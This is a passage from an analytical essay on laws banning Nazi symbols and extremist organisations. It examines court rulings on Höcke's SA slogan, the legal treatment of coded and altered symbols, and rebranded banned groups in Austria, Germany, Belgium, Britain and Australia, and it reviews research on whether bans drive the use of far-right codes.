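That finding means the slogan resembled a dog whistle. Section 86a still applied to it, because the BGH does not require a symbol to be well known. The ban can therefore cover this kind of coded language, provided the expression is itself a genuine symbol of a listed organisation.

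In Gera, on 12 December 2023, Höcke spoke the first two words and the crowd supplied the third. At least 20 more people followed the speech outside over loudspeakers. The regional court could not establish whether those who shouted "Deutschland" knew that they were completing an SA slogan. The BGH held in August 2025 that it did not need to, because Höcke was responsible in either case:

- If they knew, they and Höcke committed the offence together. Each contributed a part under an unspoken agreement, so each answers for the whole.
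- If they did not know, Höcke committed the offence through them. They were his unwitting instruments, and the law treats what they shouted as his act.

One of the two had to be true, so the court could convict without deciding which. The BGH also accepted that people may sometimes repeat a banned symbol when they report on a prosecution, including their own. They lose that protection when the report is only a pretext for propaganda.

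For Gera, the court fined Höcke 130 units of €130, the €16,900 already mentioned. Leaving out a word failed as a defence because ordinary rules on shared responsibility let the court treat his words and the crowd's as one slogan. Applying those rules required proof that Höcke wanted the crowd to finish the phrase, so the decision does not make a speaker liable for whatever an audience happens to shout.

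Höcke's lawyers also argued that section 86a violates freedom of expression. The BGH rejected this argument in both cases and noted that he was on trial for using an organisation's symbol, not for the content of an opinion.

### "Alice für Deutschland" and a hashtag in Bavaria

In January 2025, while Höcke's appeals were pending, delegates at the AfD's national conference in Riesa, Saxony, chanted "Alice für Deutschland" for Alice Weidel, the party's candidate for chancellor. When spoken, the chant differs from the SA slogan by little more than a vowel. The trials had made that slogan far better known, which also made a pun on it easier to recognize.

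The BGH's decisions of August 2025 concern the original slogan and do not settle whether the pun is illegal. Prosecutors would have to show that the pun is confusingly similar to the slogan. They could cite a 2013 decision by the higher administrative court for Berlin and Brandenburg, which applied the look-alike clause to "Siggi Heil", a variation on "Sieg Heil" that a probationary police officer had called out at a party.

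The delegates have a plausible defence, since Alice is their candidate's first name and supporters of any candidate might shout that she is "for Germany". The 2002 test is based on the overall impression on someone who is not paying close attention. This favours the prosecution when a crowd chants the words in a noisy hall, and the defence when someone prints them on a placard, where the name is easy to read. Even if a court found the chant similar enough, it would still have to establish what each speaker knew and intended. After two widely reported trials, few delegates could credibly deny having heard of the SA slogan, but that would not prove they meant to allude to it.

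A separate Bavarian case, which reached its second appeal in May 2026, concerns the slogan with "Alles", not "Alice". On 15 December 2023, three days after the Gera speech, a business consultant replied to a post on X by a member of the Thuringian parliament, who had called it absurd that the slogan was supposed to be a Nazi one. The consultant repeated the slogan twice as a hashtag and added "jetzt erst recht" ("now more than ever") with a flexed-arm emoji.

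The regional court upheld the man's conviction in LG München II's *Verwendung der Parole "Alles für Deutschland" als Kennzeichen einer ehemaligen nationalsozialistischen Organisation* (2025). He said that he had wanted to draw attention to the debate and had no sympathy for National Socialism, and the judges found no real closeness to Nazi ideas. But he had followed the controversy and was replying to a post that shared a headline about "Nazi slogans", so the court concluded that he must at least have accepted the possibility that this was one. It also found that his added words showed solidarity with the politician rather than criticism of the SA. The court considered the hashtag only a technical way to spread and index the phrase, which did not alter it as a symbol. Forty-four people had clicked on the comment, and the fine was €3,000 (100 units of €30).

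Bavaria's highest court upheld the conviction but overturned the sentence and sent sentencing back to a different chamber, according to BayObLG's *Revision, Schuldspruch, Beweiswürdigung, Vorsatz, Strafzumessung, Verbotsirrtum, Verfahrensdauer* (2026). According to the headnotes, published as BayObLG's *Fehlerhafte Strafzumessung bei Annahme eines vermeidbaren Verbotsirrtums* (2026), the regional court had accepted that the man misjudged what the law forbids, although he could have found out, so it should have shown that it had considered a lighter sentence. It had also treated an earlier offence as aggravating without sufficient grounds.

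### What a wider ban catches by mistake

A law that ignores why someone uses a symbol will also catch people who oppose the Nazis. From the early 1970s, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) accepted that using a banned symbol is no offence if the use clearly does not conflict with the ban's purpose. Courts still disagreed for decades about whether crossed-out swastikas, a common anti-Nazi emblem, were legal, and some prosecutors brought charges over them.

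The BGH ended that dispute on 15 March 2007, in the case of a seller whose goods for the punk scene showed swastikas crossed out, crushed under a boot or thrown into a bin. The court found that the wording of section 86a is too broad and that courts must exempt images that obviously and unambiguously express opposition to the organisation.

The use of a banned symbol is obviously critical only if a viewer sees the critical meaning at once and beyond doubt, according to *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a short paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). A very likely critical meaning is not enough. Legal commentators infer that irony and sophisticated metaphors may fail this test, which is a problem for satire, although artists can still invoke the separate exemption for art.

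Later rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2010 Berlin's highest criminal court found no offence when demonstrators equated the Star of David with a swastika above what looked like dripping blood. In 2018 a court in Kiel allowed an image that equated the symbols of the SA and of Antifa, the anti-fascist movement, because using the comparison to express contempt for Antifa necessarily expressed contempt for the SA too. Yet in 2022 Bavaria's highest court found that a cartoon was not exempt when it showed a soldier whom viewers would associate with Israel and, as his mirror image, a soldier with a swastika armband. The judges said the picture invited longer reflection, so its opposition to Nazism was not visible at first glance. In 2023 the same court ruled similarly on a drawing that combined the EU flag with a swastika.

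All four images used a Nazi symbol to insult someone else, and the insult only works if the viewer already despises Nazis. The Berlin and Kiel courts treated that as enough, while the Bavarian court wanted the image itself to make the rejection of Nazism plain. Someone designing a protest sign can't easily predict which approach a court will take.

In June 2026, the BayObLG continued the stricter approach in *Verwendung der einfachen Sigrune als nationalsozialistisches Kennzeichen anlässlich einer Demonstration* (2026), a case about a demonstrator's placard that showed a single Sig rune, the lightning-shaped letter that the SS used in pairs. The court ruled that displaying even one such rune is punishable, and that a critical intention alone does not make it lawful.

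Some people avoid a symbol that might be illegal before any court has ruled on it. Since the 1980s the American rock band Kiss has used an altered logo in Germany because the last two letters of the original look like Sig runes. In 2016, about three decades after the change, a Berlin court decided that the original logo is not similar enough to the runes to break the law.

These false positives result partly from the taboo. If a claim of critical intent were always enough, extremists could make it too, and courts would have to investigate the motive behind each swastika. Courts avoid much of that work by requiring opposition to be obvious, but this shifts the burden to critics whose message is subtle.

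### How long the answers took

The table gives a rough measure of the delay in these cases, counted from the first dated event in the legal record to the ruling or amendment that settled the point. The real delay was longer for signs that people had used before that event.

| Sign | Counted from | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly altered Nazi emblems | Proposal to extend the ban, 1992 | Amendment, October 1994: punishable | About 2 years |
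| Hitler Youth sleeve triangle | Amendment, October 1994 | BGH, July 2002: original need not be well known | 7 years 9 months |
| "Ruhm und Ehre der Waffen-SS" | Leipzig ruling, July 2002 | BGH, July 2005: not covered | 3 years |
| Celtic cross | Ruling on the ring, March 1997 | BGH, October 2008: generally punishable | 11 years 6 months |
| "Blood and Honour" in English | Ban on the German division, September 2000 | BGH, August 2009: translation not covered | 8 years 11 months |
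| Höcke's full slogan | Speech, May 2021 | BGH, August 2025: conviction upheld | 4 years 3 months |
| Höcke's unfinished slogan | Speech, December 2023 | BGH, August 2025: conviction upheld | 1 year 8 months |
| Slogan as a hashtag | Comment, December 2023 | Bavarian appeal, May 2026: conviction upheld | 2 years 5 months |

Courts ruled fastest on the unfinished slogan, even though it was the most inventive of the recent moves. Judges could apply existing rules on shared responsibility, so the Gera trial ended less than seven months after the speech. Courts took longest when they first had to decide what kind of sign the law covers, and two of those decisions went in the speakers' favour. Neither parliament nor the BGH has so far brought the number 88 under section 86a.

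Delay also matters in individual cases. Police searched the Bavarian consultant's house almost 14 months after he posted his comment, and he deleted it only then. His conviction may deter other people, but it came too late to limit the comment's audience.

We can't tell from these records how many people switched to codes. They include only cases that someone reported and a prosecutor pursued, so they miss most people who wear a legal 88 and everyone who gave up the swastika. Published appeals also overrepresent signs whose legality was unclear. Prosecutors leave out some cases by choice, as in 2009, when they declined to charge an artist over golden garden gnomes giving the Hitler salute because they saw the gnomes as obvious ridicule.

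Clivia von Dewitz, a legal scholar cited by Trips-Hebert, wrote in 2006 that section 86a was coming before the courts more and more often, mainly because the far right was using Nazi symbols more. If she was right, open use continued alongside the codes, and the codes at most partly replaced it. But the number of cases would also rise if police searched harder or neighbours reported more, even if the number of swastikas in public stayed the same.

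## Banned organisations that returned under new names

It is hard to infer displacement from the number of swastika cases, but researchers can compare the members, money and sometimes votes that a party or association had before a ban with those of its successor. Rebranded groups are also the easiest examples for critics of bans to cite, because a group that returns within months under another name looks like proof that the ban failed.

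### Austria and the Identitarians

Austria's provisional government passed the Prohibition Act (*Verbotsgesetz*) on 8 May 1945. The Act dissolved the Nazi party, the SS, the SA and all affiliated associations. Parliament revised it heavily in February 1947. Many of its early provisions dealt with former party members, who had to register and lost their posts, but these provisions were no longer in force by 1957. The core of the Act, which still applies, is the offence of *Wiederbetätigung*, renewed activity in the Nazi spirit.

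That offence depends on what people do, whatever they call themselves, so someone who rebuilds a Nazi organisation as a hiking club still commits it. In 1988 the Constitutional Court used the Act to outlaw a small party, the National Democratic Party.

In 1992 parliament made it an explicit offence to deny, belittle, condone or try to justify the Nazi genocide, because regional courts had disagreed about whether the older text covered this. It also cut the minimum sentence for the general offence from five years to one, because the juries that try these cases had been reluctant to convict. A revision in force since January 2024 lowered the minimum to six months for less serious cases and made Nazi memorabilia easier to confiscate. In terms of the earlier worked example, lawmakers reduced the penalty (c) to raise the probability of punishment (p).

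Two lesser laws deal with symbols. The insignia law of 1960 forbids people to wear, display or distribute the badges of any organisation banned in Austria. It also covers badges that serve as substitutes because they look similar or are clearly meant to replace the originals. Germany had no such rule until 1994. The Symbols Act of 2014 applies to groups that no Austrian authority has banned. It originally covered only Islamic State and al-Qaida, as the philosopher Wilfried Grießer noted in *Stellungnahme* (2020), his objection to the Act's later extension. Amendments added other groups, including Hamas, the Kurdish PKK and the Croatian fascist Ustasha.

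At first, none of these laws covered the Identitarian Movement Austria, founded in 2012. It campaigns against immigration with publicity stunts, and its emblem was a Greek lambda in a circle, a symbol with no Nazi past. In 2018 prosecutors in Graz failed to get its activists convicted of forming a criminal association, and Facebook removed its pages the same year. In 2019 it emerged that the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, had earlier donated money to Martin Sellner, the movement's best-known figure.

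By 2020 the activists had a second label, Die Österreicher ("The Austrians"), or DO5 for short. The Bundesgesetzblatt (2021), Austria's law gazette, explains that the 5 stands for E, the fifth letter of the alphabet, so "O5" gives "OE", the usual spelling of Ö without its dots. The far-right group took this code from the Austrian resistance to Hitler, which had used O5 in the same way. The Identitarian lambda was still legal at the time, so the group did not adopt the code because of a symbol ban.

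In July 2021, Austria's parliament extended the Symbols Act to the Identitarian Movement and Die Österreicher. Parliament's explanatory notes describe Die Österreicher as a "substitute or parallel organisation" that grew out of the movement. The Act also covers sub-groups and successors of every group it names (JUSLINE, *§ 1 SG*). The government published official descriptions of the two emblems on 6 December, more than four months after the law took effect.

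Grießer called the law dangerously boundless because it could outlaw the emblem of a legal group whose members faced no criminal charges. The anti-discrimination association Klagsverband (2021) accepted that the Identitarians might well be racist and far-right but argued that the state should act on their conduct, since they play with ambiguous symbols. It added that nobody had published the number of penalties under the Act. In the July debate, one member of parliament conceded that the law was "a rather toothless tiger" (Austrian Parliament, 2021).

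The activists carried on without the lambda. They marched in Vienna calling for "remigration", their word for the large-scale removal of immigrants and their descendants, and in November 2023 Sellner presented the idea at a private meeting in Potsdam that AfD politicians attended. The AfD added the word to its election programme in January 2025, at the same Riesa conference where delegates chanted "Alice für Deutschland". A law that lists emblems does not cover a word like this. One question filed with the Austrian Parliament after the country's 2024 election was whether the government had ordered changes to the list of emblems "so that" the Act could be enforced against the Identitarians. The wording suggests that the questioner thought the Act could not be enforced against them without such changes.

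The movement lost its emblem and its second name, while its main idea reached a far larger audience than it had in 2021. The ban did not prevent that success, but it doesn't explain it either, because Identitarians already used the word before 2021 and larger parties had their own reasons to adopt it.

### Germany's parties, associations and substitutes

In Germany, interior ministers can ban an association, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, which it has done twice.

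Former Nazi functionaries founded the Socialist Reich Party (SRP) in 1949. In May 1951 it won 11% of the vote in the state of Lower Saxony. The court banned it in October 1952, and its members of parliament lost their seats. Many of its activists moved to an existing rival, the Deutsche Reichspartei, but that party won only 3.8% in the next Lower Saxony election, in 1955. Even if all those votes had come from former SRP supporters, about two-thirds of the SRP's share would have gone elsewhere. The economic boom and competition from conservative and refugee parties explain part of this decline.

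Some of the people did return, more than a decade later. Politicians from the Deutsche Reichspartei took the lead in founding the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD) in 1964, and it came close to entering the federal parliament in 1969. The court's other ban was on the Communist Party, in 1956. Communists founded a new party with a nearly identical name in 1968, and the government let it operate instead of enforcing the rule against successors.

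The rule forbids anyone to create an organisation that pursues a banned group's unconstitutional aims in its place, or to turn an existing organisation to that purpose. Officials have to show that the new group continues the old one, for instance through the same leaders, aims and methods, but they need not build the case for a ban from the beginning. If the suspected successor is a party that existed before the ban or sits in a parliament, the Constitutional Court has to decide. Once a finding that a group is a substitute becomes final, section 86a also covers its emblems.

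A banned group that returns under a new name wants old supporters to recognise it, but whatever helps them do so can also help a ministry prove that it is the same organisation.

In the 1990s neo-Nazis tried to escape the rule by organising more loosely. After arson attacks on immigrants and asylum seekers in 1992, ministers banned several groups, including the Nationalistische Front and the Deutsche Alternative. The Free German Workers' Party claimed the protection given to political parties, but in 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that it did not qualify as a party, and the interior minister banned it as an association in 1995. Activists then set up *Kameradschaften* ("comradeships"), local groups without formal membership, statutes or a common headquarters, which kept in touch through personal contacts.

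Loose organisation gave groups only partial protection from bans, because German law treats a group as an association if people have joined for a common purpose under some organised leadership, even without formal paperwork. Ministers banned several comradeships, including the Döbeln group in 2013. But officials need more evidence to prove organised leadership when a group has no membership list. Loose organisation also limits the group itself, since without dues or a central office it has trouble raising money or directing people in other towns.

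The rule can also work slowly. Freies Netz Süd, the Bavarian successor to the Fränkische Aktionsfront, operated for almost six years before the state banned it. By then many of its activists had joined Der III. Weg, a small neo-Nazi party founded in 2013. In Dortmund, members of a banned comradeship joined the party Die Rechte within weeks of the ban in 2012. In both places, the bans pushed activists towards political parties, which ministers cannot dissolve. These parties have to publish accounts and hold congresses, which makes them easier to watch, and they have won almost no support from voters.

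The NPD was never banned, so it never needed to operate through another party. The first attempt to ban it collapsed in 2003 because the intelligence services had so many informants in its leadership that the court could not tell which of the party's conduct was its own. In 2017 the court found that the party aimed to abolish the democratic order but had no realistic chance of success, so a ban was not justified. Parliament then changed the constitution to allow a milder penalty, and in January 2024 the court excluded the party from state funding for six years.

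By then the party had already renamed itself Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), in June 2023. It wanted to escape a record of failure, as its share of the vote in federal elections had fallen from 1.6% in 2005 to 0.1% in 2021. Some members rejected the change and kept using the old name. The party had also become too small to qualify for direct state payments, so the ruling mainly cost it tax advantages.

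Of these cases, the NPD is the closest to a control. It lost nearly all its voters, mostly to the AfD, without being banned. If the court had banned it in 2003, people might now cite the same decline as proof that bans work.

### Belgium: a new name with the same voters

Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party hostile to immigration, changed its name in November 2004 after Belgium's highest court upheld the conviction of three associations that supported it for breaking the law against racism. No court had dissolved the party, but the ruling threatened its public funding and exposed its helpers to prosecution. *Defending Democracy*, a law article on party bans, counts Belgium among the countries where efforts to ban racist parties were under way at the time, though the Belgian method was indirect.

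Vlaams Blok closed and reopened within days as Vlaams Belang, with the same leaders and initials. It softened its programme, for example by demanding that only those immigrants from outside Europe who reject Flemish culture return home, rather than all of them. Its leaders were free to tell supporters that it was the same party, so supporters could recognise it almost as easily under the new name.

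Vlaams Blok won 24% of the vote for the Flemish parliament in June 2004. Under its new name, Vlaams Belang, the party won 15% in 2009, 6% in 2014 and 23% in 2024. The court ruling is unlikely to explain the decline, because the party's lowest result came ten years after the change of name, when a more moderate nationalist party was at its strongest, and its vote later recovered.

### Britain: names as criminal evidence

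Two activists founded National Action, a neo-Nazi youth group, in 2013. The British government banned it as a terrorist organisation in December 2016, after it celebrated the murder of the member of parliament Jo Cox. It had perhaps a hundred members. British law allows ministers to add an alias to an existing ban by order, without a new case against the group. They added Scottish Dawn and NS131 in September 2017, and System Resistance Network in 2020.

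Members who carried on in secret committed a serious crime, and courts convicted more than a dozen of them of membership. In 2022 a jury convicted Alex Davies, a co-founder, for helping to continue the group after the ban. Prosecutors could use any sign that a new cell was the old organisation as evidence.

In 2017, after the ban, Jack Renshaw, a former spokesman for National Action, planned to kill another member of parliament, Rosie Cooper. A disillusioned member told an anti-fascist organisation, which passed the warning on, and Renshaw was sentenced to life in prison. One plot isn't enough evidence to tell whether the ban made such plans more or less likely, but it shows that a fall in public activity is a poor measure of danger, because a person planning a murder doesn't need recruits or a recognisable name.

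### Australia: a party as shelter

The most recent case, which also moved fastest, is the National Socialist Network, founded in 2020. It had about 350 formal members and thousands of supporters, according to Ta Nea's *Neo-Nazi group NSN disbanded ahead of Labor's Hate Crime Laws* (2026), and had raised nearly $120,000 through crowdfunding. In December 2025, two men inspired by Islamic State killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. The neo-Nazis had no part in the attack, but the government responded with a law that lets it ban "hate groups" of any ideology, and named the network as one of two intended targets.

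In January 2026 the National Socialist Network announced that it would disband before the law took effect, to save former members from arrest. Baker (2026) reported in *Neo-Nazi group National Socialist Network says it will disband* that the group's related projects, including the White Australia Party, would also disband.

The party did not disappear, however. Its activists had incorporated it on 20 December 2025. By mid-May 2026 it had 1,778 members, according to *White Australia Party Inc. v The Commonwealth of Australia*, a ruling by Australia's chief justice (Gageler, 2026). That is five times the neo-Nazis' earlier membership figure, but the two numbers measure different things. A party without a member of parliament needs 1,500 members to register for federal elections, so the organisers had good reason to sign up people who would never have joined the network's disciplined core. *White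 Australia group will remain classified as a hate group* (Kirk) reports that the electoral commission rejected the party's application anyway.

On 15 May the Australian Government listed "White Australia" as a banned hate group. Its notice, *White Australia* (2026), gives the party's name as an alias and the National Socialist Network and the European Australia Movement as former names. Brennan's *High court dismisses neo-Nazi group's bid for temporary immunity from hate listing* (2026) reports that the listing remains in force if the group rebrands again. Anyone who knows of the ban now commits an offence by directing the group, remaining a member, recruiting for it or raising money to keep it going, but raising money solely for its legal challenge to the law is exempt.

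The two sides are in court partly over whether the party was a disguise. In the Commonwealth of Australia's *Defendants' Submissions* (2026), the government argues that founding it was a calculated attempt to win legal protection for racist speech. It cites a plan to work the swastika into the organisation in some form, on the theory that "then it is political communication", which the Australian constitution protects to some degree. The party relies on a 1951 judgment that struck down a law dissolving the Communist Party. The network had announced before the Bondi attack that it intended to form a party, so the new law cannot have given it the idea, though it may have given it a stronger reason to go ahead.

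Gageler refused in June to suspend the ban while the case continued. AAP's *Neo-Nazis lose court bid for stay on hate group listing* reports that the party's lawyer had warned of "an extinction of the organisation". The lawyer had an interest in making the harm sound irreparable, but a group that could change its name without losing anything would have had little reason to go to court. The full court heard the challenge in September. Garbutt-Young's *White Australia Party Inc* reports that constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey thought both sides had legitimate arguments.

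The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE), an American monitoring organisation, reports in *Far-Right Hate and Extremist Groups in Australia* (2026) that the new laws led to the closure of a handful of neo-Nazi groups. Its summary of the same research (GPAHE, 2026) also describes extremist networks as surviving government bans. Both can be true, because former members can stay in contact after a group closes.

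The three foreign cases differ most in what the successor was still allowed to do:

| | Vlaams Blok | National Action | National Socialist Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Carried over openly | Small secret cells; many convictions | 350 in the network; 1,778 in the party by May 2026; membership now a crime |
| Money | Public funding continued | Open fundraising ended | Funding the group now a crime, legal costs excepted |
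| Votes | 24% before, 15% five years later, 23% after twenty | Never a serious electoral force | None; registration refused |
| Violence | Not central to the party | One known plot to murder a politician after the ban | Too early to compare |

### Comparative research on party bans

Researchers can use election results to study bans on larger parties. Bale (2007), in *Are Bans on Political Parties Bound to Turn Out Badly?*, compared Turkey, Spain and Belgium, three democracies that had recently acted against parties with substantial support. Their later histories show that whether the bans turned out badly depends heavily on how one defines a bad outcome.

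Turkey's Constitutional Court banned the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 and its successor, the Virtue Party, in 2001. Some of their politicians then founded the AKP, which won the 2002 election and has governed ever since. The bans failed to keep these politicians from power, although the AKP at first presented itself as a conservative party and played down its Islamist roots.

Spain's Supreme Court banned Batasuna, the political wing of the Basque armed group ETA, in 2003. Courts also blocked several candidate lists that they considered its successors. The movement returned to legal politics from 2011, after its new organisations had rejected violence. ETA gave up its armed campaign the same year. The movement had kept its voters but no longer had its old relationship with ETA. The ban was only partly responsible for that result, because police pressure and weariness with the killing also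 contributed.

A later study, *Prescribing democracy*, used a dataset of parties banned in Europe between 1945 and 2015 to measure the effects of bans on whole party systems. It compared Germany, Spain and Turkey and found that banning a relevant party increased the share of votes that moved between parties from one election to the next (volatility) and reduced the extent to which the vote was divided among many parties (fragmentation).

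The finding on volatility is weak evidence that a ban scatters a party's voters, because if a renamed successor counts as a new party, volatility rises even when every supporter follows it. Lower fragmentation is stronger evidence. If every voter had followed the party to its new name, the number and size of parties would have stayed the same, so a reduction suggests that some voters went to other parties or stayed at home. But the result applies to parties large enough to affect an election, and few of the neo-Nazi groups in this section were that large.

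### Does a new name defeat a ban?

The cases of Vlaams Belang and the AKP support the view that bans fail, because their politicians kept their voters and could appeal to them in public. The Identitarian case supports a weaker form of this view, because the idea prospered even though the organisation did not. In all three cases, the state targeted a name, an emblem or a legal entity and left the people free to continue.

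The opposite view, that groups lose members, money and recognition each time they change their name, rests mainly on evidence from the SRP and National Action. The SRP's closest heir attracted only a fraction of its voters, and National Action's successors could not recruit openly. Evidence from Australia so far also supports this view, but the ban there is only months old and the court challenge could overturn it. In these cases, the authorities pursued the successor as well as the original, so activists could not safely advertise that the group was back.

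Size also affects how easily a banned organisation can tell its supporters its new name. A party with a quarter of the vote has well-known leaders, and news reports will tell voters what it is now called. A group of a hundred people has to spread the name privately, and anyone it tells might be an informant. This is one reason why the Belgian experience is a poor guide to bans on small neo-Nazi groups, and why the collapse of National Action is a poor guide to what a ban would do to the AfD.

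When membership carries a prison sentence, the cautious leave first, so those who stay on under a new name are likely to be more committed on average. A shrinking group can therefore become more dangerous per member even as it becomes less able to grow. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, acknowledged that the hatred would remain after the ban there but argued that organising would become harder, according to J-Wire's *Neo-Nazi group White Australia banned* (2026).

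## Fieldwork, crime figures and country comparisons on whether bans cause the codes

Court files and party histories rarely record why someone chose a code over an open symbol. The American sociologist Cynthia Miller-Idriss asked young people in Germany about coded far-right clothing. In her book *The Extreme Gone Mainstream* (2018), she argues that bans are ineffective, partly because they sometimes make the far right more appealing. But much of her evidence concerns motives that people would have for wearing a code even without a ban.

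### Coded clothing in two Berlin schools

In Fletcher Forum's *An Interview with Professor Cynthia Miller-Idriss*, Miller-Idriss recalled looking for a cover picture for an earlier book in 2009. Photographers who follow far-right marches and festivals let her search ten years of their pictures. During her five years away from Germany, the racist skinhead look had given way to clothes that could have come from an ordinary fashion chain.

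Miller-Idriss went on to study 2,924 images of far-right clothing, flags, stickers and badges, according to MEL Magazine's *Thor Steinar’s shirts look like Ed Hardy meets Big 5*. In *Commercialization and the Far Right*, Miller-Idriss (2018) describes a second phase of 62 interviews with students and teachers at two vocational schools with a history of far-right students. Williams (2018), in *Book Review*, notes that both schools were in Berlin and that only two participants were female, and suggests extending the research to the deindustrialised towns of eastern Germany.

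Before 2002, sellers at far-right concerts offered cheap printed T-shirts. Thor Steinar changed the market when it launched that year with well-made, expensive clothes that alluded to Nazi and colonial history and Norse myth. German courts argued over its logo in the 2000s. By 2018, more than a dozen German brands were selling similar coded clothes.

In *What Makes a Symbol Far Right?*, Miller-Idriss (2019) describes showing 51 students pictures of far-right clothes and symbols in 2013 and 2014. One T-shirt had a passenger ship and the words "Sweet Home Madagascar", an allusion to a Nazi plan to deport Europe's Jews to the island. Only three understood the allusion. Four understood a shirt about the SS expeditions to Tibet, and one of them had guessed from the old German lettering and the word "expedition".

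These results are hard to explain by the law alone. A designer who only wanted to avoid prosecution could use the number 88, which is legal in Germany and far better known than an allusion that more than 90% of these students missed. Such an obscure code also conveys very little of what a swastika conveys.

However, students could recognize a far-right shirt by its brand without decoding the picture. Some who misread the allusions knew that their schools banned the brands for their far-right connections. The bans may have helped teach students which brands were far-right.

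### What school bans changed

Miller-Idriss's clearest example of a ban that produced a code comes from fieldwork in the early 2000s. After a German school banned the number 88, students started wearing T-shirts with a subtraction whose answer is 88, she wrote in HuffPost in 2017. The ban very probably caused this, since students who can wear the number itself have little reason to wear a subtraction instead. But this is a single anecdote, and she doesn't say how many students wore the number before the ban or the subtraction after it.

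Any teacher who knew what 88 meant could work out the subtraction and recognize the code. The students who wore it were probably mocking the rule, since they could have worn a plain shirt if they only wanted to avoid trouble.

Her interviews fit this reading. MEL Magazine reports that some young people told her they found the brands cool because they were banned. In The New Republic's *The Far Right’s Secret Weapon*, she said many did not understand why their schools had banned certain brands and saw the bans as "one more arbitrary rule to follow". She told Fletcher Forum that bans have "directly contributed to the game-playing culture" that makes codes fun.

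All of this is better evidence about school rules than about criminal law. Every student she interviewed lived under section 86a, so she could not compare them with similar students who did not. Teenagers who enjoy provoking a teacher may also react differently to the threat of prosecution.

After the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, Miller-Idriss came to think that a ban could be worth having, even if it does not weaken the far right, because it shows what a community stands for and makes minorities feel safer. She does not conclude that schools should drop their bans.

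When staff fail to enforce the rules, some students don't bother with codes. In *The undercover dispatch*, Luigi describes how a reporter for the magazine *Stern* posed as a substitute teacher and saw students give Hitler salutes and draw swastikas, sometimes during lessons. Many teachers and administrators reacted weakly or not at all. An undercover investigation cannot establish how common this is, but it suggests that a law does little to encourage codes where nobody expects punishment.

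### Play, belonging and profit

*Trying on Extremism*, the first chapter of Miller-Idriss's book, describes how two emotional impulses, to belong to a group and to rebel against adult society, draw young men to the far right. It mentions legal bans only as one of many outside influences, alongside crime, terrorist attacks, refugee crises and the growth of far-right parties.

Miller-Idriss and Graefe-Geusch (2023), in *Fitting in, Standing out*, argue that adolescents use style to explore what it means to belong to a group and to be noticed for being different. Coded clothes can satisfy both impulses because they mark the wearer as an insider and annoy adults, but don't require a shaved head that identifies the wearer everywhere. Some interviewees wore the brands for simpler reasons, either to frighten people or because everyone else in the neighbourhood did.

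Humour was also part of the appeal. One T-shirt showed a hanged stick figure with a phrase from the name of an anti-racist concert, and almost everyone who saw the picture laughed. Miller-Idriss considers the humour the most dangerous aspect of the clothes, because jokes can accustom young people to violence against the victims. The joke would work just as well in a country without a symbol ban.

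Companies have their own reason to prefer ambiguity, since it widens their market. When MEL Magazine wrote about Thor Steinar, the clothing brand had 47 shops in six countries. Of these, 31 were in Eastern Europe and Russia, where some customers reportedly did not know that the clothes were linked to Nazism. Those customers would not buy an openly Nazi shirt, even if it were legal.

A private company's decision also helped create the market for far-right brands. Far-right Germans used to wear the British sports brand Lonsdale for the letters in its name. According to a guide from AStA FU, the student union of the Freie Universität Berlin, far-right groups began to create their own brands after Lonsdale stopped supplying far-right shops and ran an anti-racist campaign. The guide attributes number and letter codes to both law enforcement and pressure from civil society.

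Rebellion is the hardest motive to separate from bans, because rebelling requires a rule to break. But that rule can be a strong taboo rather than a law, as the American far right shows.

### The same codes without a ban

The US Constitution protects the public display of a swastika in almost all circumstances, yet American extremists use codes too. David Lane coined the slogan behind the number 14 in an American prison. He also wrote a tract called *88 Precepts*, and white supremacists often combine the two numbers as 1488. It is less clear who first used 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", but American extremists have no symbol ban to evade when they use it.

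One advantage of these numbers, unrelated to secrecy, is that they fit easily in a username or a small tattoo, where a fourteen-word slogan would be too long.

Stigma also gives people a reason to use codes. Even in countries with lax laws, according to The New Republic, it is not socially acceptable to walk around in a swastika T-shirt. Private employers in the United States can usually dismiss someone for wearing one, and some of the Charlottesville marchers lost their jobs after people identified them from photographs. Universities, internet companies and payment services also excluded hate groups after the rally. In the earlier worked example, the cost of punishment (c) is therefore above zero even without a ban, although people other than prosecutors impose it.

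Americans have also created codes that conceal very little. In 2015 far-right users of online message boards adopted Pepe the Frog, a friendly cartoon character, and circulated pictures of him in Nazi uniform and Ku Klux Klan robes. By autumn 2016 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, had added Pepe to its database of hate symbols. The frog is very unlikely to have begun as a way to hide Nazi imagery, because many of the pictures showed that imagery openly.

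American far-right symbols seem to need less decoding than European ones. The sociologist Virag Molnar told The New Republic that Europe has a large stock of old symbols that successive regimes have used, banned and recycled, whereas the American far right has few ambiguous ones. The law may also contribute, since people who can legally fly a swastika have less need of a substitute. Comparing the two places as they are now cannot separate these explanations.

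Germany and the United States also influence each other. Lane's slogan spread to Germany, and Americans can order coded clothes from European shops. If Americans copied codes that German bans encouraged, some American codes are an indirect effect of German law, and the comparison understates the effect of bans.

### What the law still explains

The law's influence is clearest when extremists remove only the illegal part of a symbol. The Nazi eagle held a swastika in its talons. Far-right groups still use the eagle, but AStA FU notes that, because of legal restrictions, they often leave the swastika's place blank or put another symbol there. Stigma doesn't explain the blank space well, because people who object to the Nazi eagle will probably recognise it without the swastika. The same reasoning applies to the slightly altered emblems that Germany's parliament outlawed in 1994.

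The law probably explains only part of the popularity of 88, and it explains the obscure T-shirts least of all. Researchers could test this with photographs of rallies. Eagles without swastikas should be much rarer among American neo-Nazis than among German ones, while 88 should be fairly common among both.

### Open symbols in the crime figures

German police count violations of sections 86 and 86a together as propaganda offences. The figures for 2025 come from BMI's *2025 Report on the Protection of the Constitution*, and those for the two earlier years come from the previous edition, *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2024*.

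| Year | Propaganda offences | All politically motivated offences | Propaganda share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 19,905 | 60,028 | 33.2% |
| 2024 | 31,229 | 84,172 | 37.1% |
| 2025 | 30,397 | 85,837 | 35.4% |

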